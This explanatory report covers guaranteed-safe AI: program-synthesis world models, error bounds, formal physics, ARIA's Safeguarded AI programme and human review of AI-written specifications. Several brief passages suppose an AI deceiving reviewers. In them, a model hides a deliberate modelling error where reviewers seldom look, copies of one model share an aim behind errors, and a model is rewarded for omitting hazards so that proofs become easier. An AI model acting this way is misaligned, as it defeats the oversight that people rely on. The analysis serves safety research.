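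The theorem assumes that the true rules are among the programs under consideration, which is what a safety engineer would want to establish. It also guarantees only that the agent will reach its goal, after up to nine wrong predictions in this example. A wrong prediction is harmless when the agent walks into a locked door, but on a power grid it could cause a blackout.

WorldCoder did well in its test worlds. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, it needed only 50 actions to learn a program that also worked on levels with more boxes. Reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data surely included text about Sokoban, but an agent that relied on the same knowledge and reasoned before each move solved only about 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleport gates that stop working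 when a box blocks them. In AlfWorld, a simulated household with fridges and microwaves, it wrote more than 250 lines of code.

WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens (word fragments) on Sokoban, at a cost of about $15, and could then act indefinitely without calling the language model again. A new goal in a world it has already modelled takes at most one more call. An agent that consults a language model before every move needs a call for each one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the difference between a language model that simulates the world and one that builds a simulation of it. The difference matters for safety because people can trust a program they have checked without trusting GPT-4, which wrote it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that they can inspect, replay and verify the program separately from the language model.

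They would be checking a best guess, though. WorldCoder's program gives exactly one next state for each action, whereas a safety proof requires a sound over-approximation, which allows everything that can happen. The program also leaves out chance and represents every state as a list of discrete facts. Tang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and think probabilistic programs could handle chance.

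### Successors, and the distance to a power grid

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, added randomness and moved from grids to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In their system, a language model writes many small programs instead of one long one, and each program gives probabilities for what happens next. The system raises each probability to the power of the program's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a program with weight 2 gives a ball an 80% chance of bouncing, and another with weight 1 gives it 30%. The products are 0.8² × 0.3 = 0.192 for a bounce and 0.2² × 0.7 = 0.028 for no bounce, so the combined chance of a bounce is about 87%.

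Multiplying the programs' probabilities means that a single program can remove a danger from the whole model by wrongly giving it a probability of zero, however likely the other programs make it. A cautious modeller with unreliable programs would instead keep every outcome that any program allowed.

Other papers focus on what the language model contributes. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), the language model proposes which causes to include in a world model that allows for chance. According to the paper, PoE-World and a similar system had not been tested in complex environments that involve chance. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) notes that some earlier systems relied heavily on people for their general concepts. Its language model forms reusable concepts from experience, and the resulting agent needed less experience than WorldCoder in games such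 as Sokoban. *Mind-Studio* (2026) covers games in which the player sees only part of the state, but its language model uses a prepared file about the game's setting.

*PatchWorld* (2026) matters most for dangerous settings because it builds its programs from records of past behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to experiment. It repairs a program wherever a record contradicts it. Across seven test environments, *PatchWorld* reports an average success rate of 76.4% for agents that used the programs to look one step ahead. It also reports that a memory rule added by people made the predicted observations more accurate but the agents' decisions worse, so accuracy isn't a reliable guide to usefulness.

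All of these worlds are games or simulations. A power grid has continuous voltages and flows, which operators know only through sensors that can fail. Demand and storms vary by chance. Since nobody can let an agent learn by causing blackouts, it would have to learn from records, as PatchWorld does, and these contain few dangerous events because operators work hard to prevent them. A hospital is even less like a game or simulation, because part of its state is unmeasured, such as an undiagnosed infection, and the staff change what they do when a new system arrives.

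*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) is a vision paper that proposes adding a verifier to the loop and reports no experiments. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a small model of it in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance. A checking program would then test the PRISM model against a specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to fix it. For instance, if a delivery robot in a warehouse found a corridor blocked, the language model would revise the specification and the PRISM model, and the robot would use them to plan a new route.

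The checker in this loop compares one text with another, so nothing is tested against the real world until the robot moves. Delgrange also suggests using the checker's verdicts as rewards to train the language model. That seems risky, because the language model could be rewarded for leaving the forklifts out of a warehouse model, which makes it much easier to prove that the robot never hits one. The training would need a separate reward for world models that match what the robot observes.

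This approach relies on general knowledge in several places. Tang and colleagues chose which objects and properties the world model would include. GPT-4 then supplied guesses about keys and doors, which is largely why so few actions were enough. GPT-4 is a general model but far behind the 2026 frontier, so these results are consistent with the view that writing world models takes broad knowledge, but they don't support the stronger claim that it takes the newest systems. The experiments hardly test the ability to notice what a world model is missing. The loop finds a missing rule only after a prediction fails, but on a power grid someone should know that hot lines can sag into trees before it happens.

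### A network that learns the dynamics

The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that models written as code are interpretable and verifiable, and that neural networks can only approximate them. This advantage depends on having a person or language model that can write the rules. When neither can, a neural network can learn the rules from data, and safety then depends on how wrong the network might be.

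Such networks usually work with a simplified state. A model of a warehouse robot, for example, might keep only its position and speed. The abstraction error is the gap between the real robot's simplified state after a tenth of a second and the state the model predicts from the same simplified starting point. If the wheels slip and the robot moves 9 cm while the model predicts 10 cm, the error in position is 1 cm.

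The next prediction starts from a position that is already wrong. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε of its own, the error after n steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

L is below 1 for a system that settles, like a marble in a bowl, and above 1 for one where small differences grow, like a marble on a hilltop. In the table, ε is 1 cm.

| L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
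|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 57 cm | 11.6 m |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 1.9 m | 455 m |

These are worst cases, which a guarantee has to use even though real errors often partly cancel out. If the robot's planned path passes 50 cm from a worker who is standing still, and L is 1.1, the model can rule out a collision for 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds. Halving the one-step error extends that only to 25 steps.

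Delgrange wants to use such bounds to decide how far ahead an agent may plan. Ammann has argued that short guarantees can achieve a lot when combined with a backup controller like the one Hasuo describes for cars, because the verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. For a warehouse robot that can stop within half a second, 18 steps are plenty, but many medical treatments have no equivalent of stopping.

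All of this depends on knowing ε. Engineers can measure it by comparing predictions with what happened. If 3,000 trips produce no error above 1 cm, they can be 95% confident that larger errors occur in fewer than about one in a thousand similar trips. Delgrange gives an example of a different kind of trip, in which a robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. He proposes updating the error estimate as data comes in and having the verifier mark such a route as uncertified. He notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume either that the data won't change in character or that the agent has explored everything.

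Planning tends to make this worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If twenty routes are equally safe in reality, a planner that maximises predicted clearance will choose the one whose clearance the model overestimates most. The errors that affect the plan are therefore larger than the model's average error on recorded data.

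Proving a bound would avoid these problems, but a proof needs premises about the environment. Delgrange observes that methods that build verification into training either assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, require the full dynamics to be known, or don't work for large problems. Another approach, which resembles over-approximation, keeps every model consistent with the data and changes behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. So far it has worked mainly in small settings with a great deal of data.

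A model can also have a small abstraction error and still leave out something important. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations may be the same for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. In the warehouse, a worker kneeling behind a pallet has no effect on delivery times until the robot hits him, so a network trained to predict delivery times may not learn to represent him. The abstraction error covers only the quantities the model keeps, so it can be small in a model that tracks the robot's position to the centimetre but contains no people.

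A narrow model can learn the dynamics without general knowledge. People supply that knowledge earlier, when they choose the sensors and decide which outcomes count and where to collect data. This makes learned dynamics the best case for specialised systems, as long as engineers who know the warehouse have thought of the worker and the forklifts.

### Physics that a computer can check

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Level 4 models are formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics, which requires stating those laws in a formal language.

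Some of that work has begun in Lean. In comments under Dickson's essay in 2024, Omohundro said that Mathlib, Lean's main library, covered most of an undergraduate mathematics curriculum and was starting to add probability and physics. He also mentioned a chemical physics group formalising its field. He called such efforts new and often incomplete, but expected AI to translate textbooks and design manuals into formal models. The coverage he described was still mostly mathematics, far short of what a model of a power station's pumps, transformers and alloys would need.

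Even a correctly translated textbook law can be applied where it doesn't hold. For a 10-litre cylinder of carbon dioxide at 20 °C and 57 bar, the ideal gas law gives a mass of about 1 kg. But carbon dioxide turns to liquid at about that pressure, so the cylinder could hold more than 7 kg. A proof that a leak can't make the air in a small room dangerous could therefore follow correctly from the formal law but underestimate the mass of carbon dioxide by a factor of seven. Someone has to know that the law doesn't apply here, or the library has to state the law's limits in a form the verifier will enforce.

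Omohundro and his critics disagreed about how much the laws of physics alone provide. He cited a paper by the physicist Sean Carroll arguing that known physics completely describes everything in ordinary experience, away from black holes and at particle energies below 10^11 electron volts (chemical bonds involve less than 10). One commenter offered to bet against this, arguing that nobody can compute what the fundamental theory predicts about turbulence or manufacturing, so nobody would notice if it were wrong there. Somebody who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze couldn't predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. Engineers instead use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and fit many of them to measurements.

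Another commenter, who had worked on simulating molecules, defended the physics. They said that with unlimited computing power, the known laws would give the right freezing point for water, and that physicists know roughly what they lose at each simplification. As evidence that researchers don't adjust their methods to get the right answer, the commenter noted that the standard way of calculating the band gap, an important property of semiconductors, gave values that were too small for decades. This is good evidence of honesty, but a safety proof that used a method with a persistent error would also need a proven limit on that error. The same commenter said they probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

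Carroll's claim could therefore be true without providing a usable model of a power station. It implies that a correct description exists, but engineers need one that a verifier can work with.

Omohundro's better argument is that a proof doesn't require simulation. A weight on a spring keeps its total energy. If that energy is 0.5 joules and the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the weight can never be more than 10 cm from its resting point. Unlike the bounds in the table, this one doesn't grow with time. It still holds with friction, which only takes energy away, but a push from outside could break it. Where engineers can find such a quantity, they can prove a lot about a system from very little information. Another commenter doubted that such a simple quantity exists for complex neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail but thought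 people could still constrain it.

Omohundro also argued that engineers already have the models they need. People cross about five million bridges, failures are rare, and an AI could prove in Lean that a new bridge follows the existing design rules. The commenter who had offered the bet replied that those rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro accepted that today's practices probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. Formalising the rules would still catch honest mistakes, and anyone could check the proof, but protection from a hostile designer requires a model of how bridges fail that goes beyond those rules.

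In March 2024 a container ship lost power and knocked down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro cited the case as an example of poor safety engineering, and another commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The calculation is impossible at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, which assumes that power sources never fail. A useful model needs a level of detail somewhere in between, and the laws of physics don't determine that level or which threats to include. Omohundro replied that the aim is to bound the probability of failures and limit the damage they do. He asked why the ship had no anchor that drops automatically when its systems fail, and why the port hadn't sent tugboats with it. Both questions come from knowledge of ships and harbours, which a library of formal physics wouldn't provide.

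## What happened when ARIA planned specialised models for this work?

Omohundro hopes that AI will turn textbooks and design manuals into formal models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £18m to develop AI for this kind of work, then cancelled the project before choosing anyone to do it. The £18m was part of a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper that gave guaranteed safe AI its name, designed the programme and was its first director.

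### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, built the programme around three objections that he hoped to disprove. The first was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second was that an AI trained to meet such a specification would cost too much to compete, and the third was that businesses wouldn't adopt it anyway. Each objection had its own strand of work:

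- Scaffolding would produce a language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to store and check them.
- Machine learning would produce the AI that helps people write all three, and would train controllers that a verifier can check.
- Applications would put a verified system into use somewhere that mattered.

The strands were meant to be combined in what Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper, which lets an AI act only within limits that people have agreed. For an electricity grid, AI models and engineers would write a world model of the grid and a specification, and teams of people would audit both. Another AI would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Once the controller was running, a monitor and a backup controller would guard it, much like those that Strauss and Mitsch, and also Hasuo, describe for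 cars.

Dalrymple's example specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. "Doing nothing" is a default, like the ones in the definition by Beckers and colleagues, and it needs careful definition here. If the AI has replaced the system that balances supply and demand on a power grid, the grid would soon black out if the AI did nothing. Almost no blackout would then count against the AI, unless somebody decided that "doing nothing" means leaving the old system in charge.

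He didn't want to decide in advance what kinds of things a model could contain. The language would let experts write many kinds of model and join them together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for power in a grid model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 projects on the theory behind this language, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

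In the machine-learning strand, AI systems would read physical quantities from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extract equations from scientific papers, propose models from data alone, and discuss parts of a model with engineers, much as programmers review each other's code. This work covers two of the five tasks, modelling and translation. Dalrymple's examples for the strand didn't include finding hazards. He gave the choice of acceptable risk to a separate group of social scientists, who would develop ways for the people affected to deliberate about it.

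These models would have been specialised only in a limited sense. Dalrymple planned to fine-tune AI that was already at or near human level, rather than train a small model only on formal logic. He was therefore assuming that writing the specifications requires broad knowledge.

He was also selective about where to apply the method. Scientists had to already understand a field informally and be able to measure it, and small differences in starting conditions couldn't make it unpredictable. The difficulty should come from having "a lot of moving parts". His candidates included grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials. By April 2025, nine teams were working in the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

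ARIA intended the £18m, almost a third of the budget, for a single non-profit organisation with strict security, because the techniques could also help people misuse AI. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) dates the call for the main award to 27 June 2025.

### The change of plan

ARIA never made that award. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable: "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at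 once, and the chief executive agreed.

The £18m went to the scaffolding strand, now called tooling. Innovate UK Business Connect had listed ARIA's budget for the strand's software and user interface as £14.2m, so the extra money could more than double that spending. Dalrymple reasoned that stronger general models would make good use of the tools, and that AI companies would want to train models on them, because a proof checker is hard for a model in training to cheat. Feedback from the checker should produce better provers, but specification writing has no comparable checker.

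Ammann, who had by then become programme director, gives a second reason for changing course in *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which Dalrymple's original plan depended on, had become less likely. Dalrymple had modelled two rivals, each choosing between unconstrained AI and AI used only with quantitative guarantees. The outcome in his model depended on how many years the safe route would take and what fraction of unconstrained AI's economic value it would deliver in the meantime.

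In 2024, he thought people expected the safe route to take about 30 years and deliver 3% of the value, so neither rival would want to cooperate. If the programme could change their expectations to 13 years and 6%, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each side prefers the safe route if the other takes it too. The demonstration alone still wouldn't have been enough, because each side would have needed to trust the other.

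Another reason ARIA gave for dropping the planned second round of physical applications was that the strand had wrongly assumed that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so if an attacker can download a comparable model, a provably safe grid controller does not stop that model from breaking into the grid's computers. Making those computers harder to attack protects the grid whichever AI the attacker uses.

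| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the AI | One non-profit fine-tunes frontier models | Teams use whatever AI they can get |
| What the tools are for | Mainly the control of physical systems | Software, hardware, physical systems and scientific models |
| First applications | Fields such as grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| Wider aim | International agreement on gatekeepers | Societies that can better withstand attacks and accidents |

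Two of these changes have little to do with whether AI can write specifications. ARIA might have moved to cybersecurity because it was urgent, even if its fine-tuned models had been working well.

### Why software comes first

Ammann still wants to move from cybersecurity to embedded devices, then to energy, transport and medical equipment, and also to scientific models of things like the climate. She suggests checking some of these scientific models for consistency instead of proving them correct, because the causes they describe are uncertain.

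But software is an easier place to start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for proposals, explains that in "pure cyber", where an attacker can only send bits to a machine, the ways to attack are bounded and engineers can in principle describe them all. That suits the approach that looked promising for ordinary traffic and unknown bugs, where the specification covers the machine receiving the messages.

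The definition excludes tricking an employee into giving up a password, tampering with software before delivery, badly configured systems, and information leaked physically, such as through a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even with perfect proofs, other defences would have to prevent most of the damage.

One of ARIA's example targets, a program that decides which devices may connect to each other over a private network, shows how convenient the remaining part is to specify. The specification fits in a sentence or two: only authenticated and authorised devices can find and reach the resources that the access policy allows them, even after somebody adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. It doesn't require physical estimates, such as how hard a lorry can brake. The network's owner decides the policy, and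 the engineers assume that whoever issues identities does so correctly. The proof would therefore still hold if an administrator enrolled a thief's laptop, even though the thief could then connect.

Even so, some of the modelling is missing. A proof about a program on a real processor needs an exact account of what each instruction does. ARIA points out that manufacturers typically describe their instructions in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and that people discover the ambiguities in them when two chips behave differently.

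The call commits teams to eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, an independent red team (experts hired to attack it) spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Because the proofs are machine-checked, a successful attack would usually point to a fault in the specification or its assumptions. The cycle therefore tests how well teams write specifications, though only for software.

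In November 2026, ARIA announced eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22m on its *Safeguarded AI* page, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page did not yet include any results. ARIA was still inviting further proposals on the programme's funding page that month.

### How much the decision proves

Dalrymple's change of mind is good evidence about what a well-informed person expected in late 2025, since he had designed the fine-tuning project himself and had strong reason to want it to succeed. The evidence he gave publicly was a chart from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a software task, in human working time, a model can complete. Ammann's thesis adds Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. None of these measures whether a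 model can write a specification. In the rewriting test, the existing toolkit already defined what the new program had to do, which a specification writer would normally have to work out.

The forecast looks best for proving. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs that provably met them. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. For comparison, the verified operating-system core seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line and a half per working day.

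Ammann gives a more striking example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. As Dalrymple predicted, nobody had to fine-tune a model for it.

The zlib theorem is also a good example of an easy specification, because it is one line long and needs no model of anything outside the program. But a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too, and the theorem doesn't cover a malicious file that no compressor produced. An engineer worried about attackers would have to think of that case and add a second theorem.

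Experiments on the other tasks give the forecast mixed support. Schön and colleagues found that general models have caught up with fine-tuned ones at translation, but in automotive tests by Wu and colleagues, general models were still poor at judging hazards. Ammann wrote in the same letter that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard". In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article from late 2026, Metz reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups are now building AI to verify software, which fits Dalrymple's expectation that others would do the work. Metz adds that someone must still write the specification first, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the program.

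The cancellation also doesn't show that fine-tuning wouldn't have helped. Suppose fine-tuning gave a model an advantage equal to a year of general progress but took eighteen months (both figures are invented). By the time the fine-tuned model was ready, the newest general models would be six months ahead of it, so cancelling would make sense even though the training worked. Cancelling would make less sense if a team could quickly repeat the training on each new model and keep its advantage. ARIA didn't run the project, so nobody knows how its fine-tuned models would have compared with general ones.

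The case therefore supports the view that general models will do much of this work, but it provides little evidence about the narrower specialised models in the five-step argument, which ARIA never planned to use. It also doesn't show whether the model writing the specifications must be among the strongest of its day.

The programme's best evidence so far on physical systems concerns how people obtain the knowledge that goes into a model. One of the earlier application teams, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of models of its processes. ARIA let the teams in that round finish and considered extending a few of them. Ammann's open questions include how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields and whether to open another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year.

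## Who can check a specification that an AI wrote?

If AI models write thousands of proofs, nobody has to read them, because a program of a few hundred lines can check each one, but somebody still has to read the specifications. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proofs become easier to produce.

Two people who distrust each other can run their own checkers on a proof and get the same answer, because each step either follows the rules of logic or breaks them. A specification has no such independent standard. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether it is correct, since only the user knows what they wanted. For physical systems, even the user's judgment isn't enough. A haulage company knows that it wants its lorries to stop in time, but it may be wrong about how hard they can brake, and it can only find out by measuring.

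### Accepting the right behaviour and rejecting the wrong

Without a standard for the whole specification, Lahiri proposes measuring two of its properties. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. (Unlike the soundness of an over-approximation, this is a property of the specification, not of the world model.)

Testers can estimate a specification's soundness and completeness before anyone has written the program. They collect some inputs with the correct output for each, and the specification is sound on those tests if it accepts them all. Then they alter the outputs to make them wrong and measure completeness as the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

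In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers rated it strong. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, because an empty list has no elements to violate them.

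If the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The corrected specification requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

| Result | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | no | accepts | rejects |
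| empty | no | accepts | rejects |

GPT-4's version is sound on this test but rejects only two of the four wrong results, so its completeness is 50%. Automated testing exposed the flaw. Across the whole evaluation, the testing found three specifications with the wrong rating and two with copying errors, and the human labellers had missed all five.

This still requires a person, since somebody had to supply 2, 3 as the correct result. But that is much easier to judge than whether a logical formula is strong enough.

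The same mistake can be dangerous in a physical system. An insulin pump for a woman with type 1 diabetes could make her lose consciousness by giving too much insulin, so the obvious safety rule is that the pump must never give a dose that takes her blood glucose below 4 mmol/L. A pump that never gives any insulin satisfies this rule, and a verifier could prove that without a model of the patient. But her body makes almost no insulin, so she might be dangerously ill within a day or two.

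An engineer could add a second rule that whenever her glucose has been above 10 mmol/L for two hours, the pump must bring it below 10 within the next four. The idle pump would fail this rule. But an infection can make the body resist insulin so strongly that no safe dose would meet the deadline. The two rules together would then reject a pump that does as well as any doctor could, which makes the specification unsound.

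Engineers are likely to notice an unsound specification, because good designs keep failing it. An incomplete specification is harder to notice, because designs that should fail it pass. One easy precaution is to test every specification automatically against a few useless systems that it should reject, such as one that does nothing and one that always gives the largest dose.

Beyond such simple checks, Lahiri's measures are harder to apply to the pump. A program can generate wrong lists by changing the right one, and anyone can see that they are wrong. For the pump, the output to check is the patient's glucose over a night, which depends on her supper and exercise. The testers need a world model to generate realistic nights and a clinician to judge which ones are acceptable, and two clinicians may disagree.

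### How well people review

The best evidence that people can do this kind of review comes from software. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 15 programmers using a tool called TiCoder. Lahiri, a co-author, later described the participants as professional developers, although nine of them came from universities.

Each programmer did three short Python tasks. In each task, an AI assistant offered five candidate programs, of which one was correct and four had bugs that GPT-3.5 had made, and the programmer had to find the correct one. The assistant worked differently in each task:

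- In one task, it simply showed all five programs.
- In another, TiCoder first showed two test cases and asked whether each should pass. It then removed the programs that disagreed with the answers.
- In the third, TiCoder showed only the inputs, and the programmer had to supply the correct outputs.

Programmers judged the code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they only had to accept or reject test cases. They also reported much less mental effort and didn't take significantly more or less time. When they had to supply the outputs, they were correct 64% of the time, not a statistically significant improvement on 40%.

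One test asked for the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it. When programmers had to work out the answer themselves, half of them said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if TiCoder had proposed 3, people might not have caught the error. They also warn that a wrong answer from the user makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

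They then ran a larger test with a simulated user who never made mistakes. Five accept-or-reject answers raised a small, 7-billion-parameter coding model's success rate from 28% to 70% on one set of problems. GPT-4-turbo, a far larger model, reached 70% without asking any questions. These models are old, but the result supports the idea that human judgement can make up for a good deal of missing ability in a specialised model, at least on short problems with a reliable user.

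No study seems to have measured how well engineers review AI-written specifications for a real machine. In the closest one, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, checked specifications for simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each specification was in signal temporal logic, the language of the car-following rule. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, which meant avoiding the opposing robots and bringing the flag home. If not, they had to say whether some plans would lose or no plan could meet the specification.

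They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People usually approved valid specifications, but they also usually approved ones that allowed their team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety reviewer. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Presenting the formula in English or as a decision tree didn't help significantly. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better overall but were just as confident when they were wrong.

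Training may not be an easy remedy. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people work through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who had active learning, active learning with feedback, or neither.

The difference from TiCoder probably has a lot to do with what people were asked to judge. A programmer checking a test case judges one concrete result, whereas a reviewer checking a formula has to consider every plan it allows, including plans they haven't been shown. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example behaviour alongside a specification. They also suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, so that they can't simply approve the one they are given.

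### Tools for reviewers

ARIA's plans are similar. Ammann's thesis divides the work on tools for people into several capabilities, three of which directly concern specifications. Authoring tools would let people and AI models together write world models and specifications, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text. Elicitation tools would help people state their goals and assumptions, including knowledge that they have never put into words or that is spread across several people. Auditing tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

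For the insulin pump, authoring might turn a nurse's note, "don't let her go low overnight", into a formula with a glucose limit and a time of day. Elicitation might reveal that the patient takes the pump off to swim, and auditing would show the nurse the idle pump. Ammann hopes tools like these will let a small team of people audit the work of many more AI agents, but the thesis reports no measurements of how well such tools work.

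Reviewers also have to catch accidental or deliberate errors in the model of the world, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the model is wrong. Ammann is unwilling to automate the modelling fully because of such errors.

For example, injected insulin keeps working for several hours, but an AI's model of the patient might treat each dose as finished after one hour. One could then prove that her glucose never falls below 4 mmol/L even if the pump gives several doses in a row. In reality, the doses would add up and she could collapse.

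An AI might make that simplification by mistake, or deliberately because it looks reasonable. The reviewer has to find the same omission in either case, but an AI that wanted to mislead would put the error where reviewers are least likely to look. Reviewers would therefore catch fewer deliberate errors than their success with honest mistakes suggests. Ammann lists as an open question how much help people can safely get from AI, and says the answer depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

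### Counterexamples and second opinions

A narrow tool that searches for counterexamples has no aims of its own. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes one that works without a language model. The tool lists all the formulas, possibly millions, up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. Then it takes two of them, finds a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula and often many more.

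In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. A weaker rule would require only that a delivery follow every pickup at some point. The tool shows the user the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver", which only the weaker rule allows. The user rejects the sequence, which eliminates the weaker rule without the user having to read a formula.

Roy and Huang tested the tool on 36 target formulas, and it found every one when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed fewer than seven more answers on average. That is very little work, but the user was a computer program that always answered correctly. One wrong answer would eliminate the right formula. The tool also knew roughly how long the formula should be and handled at most three kinds of event at a time.

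A narrow tool for checking specifications can't go beyond what its model contains. For example, if its list of events leaves out "drop", it will never show the user a robot dropping a vase.

Roy and Huang also prove how much a user can learn from a final round of checks on randomly chosen sequences. As with the warehouse robot's 3,000 trips, a hundred checks without a disagreement limit the formula's error rate to about 3%, and getting to one in a thousand would take 3,000 checks, or 50 hours at a minute each. For a safety rule, the random sequences may also contain few of the rare events that cause accidents.

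General models could supply some of the missing breadth, and people could have several of them check one another's work. This works well if the models' mistakes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three models misses 20% of the hazards in a system. If the misses are independent, the three together miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each model's misses are hazards that no model learned about because nobody has written about them, the three together miss at least 10%, and adding a fourth model hardly helps. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may not be independent.

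Lahiri suggests a related check that compares a program with its documentation and formal annotations. If the same model wrote all three after misunderstanding the request, they may agree and still be wrong. Having copies of one model check each other's work protects even less against deliberate errors, because the copies might share the aim behind those errors.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because it shows a reviewer where to look. TiCoder uses it this way, choosing test cases on which the candidate programs give different results. Lahiri notes that this takes a lot of computation for large programs, because the tool has to generate many versions to find the disagreements.

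The two approaches would probably work best together. General models could suggest events and hazards that the specification leaves out, a narrow tool could turn each suggestion into a concrete case, and a person could judge it. Rejecting a bad suggestion would take a few minutes, so people could use the models' broad knowledge without having to trust them. The specification would still omit any hazard that no model or person thought of.

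### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A reviewer can confirm that a specification contains the limit somebody chose, but not that the right person chose it. The woman with the insulin pump can discuss her limits with her doctor. If an AI controls a chemical plant, the people affected include workers and neighbours, who may want different limits.

Ammann's thesis examines how such choices can be well informed and legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. It proposes adding mathematical methods for combining people's preferences to the deliberation that Dalrymple had planned. These include methods for cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. Ammann's programme has funded six teams on the social side of the work. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group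 decision. Another, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on specifications that come from public deliberation.

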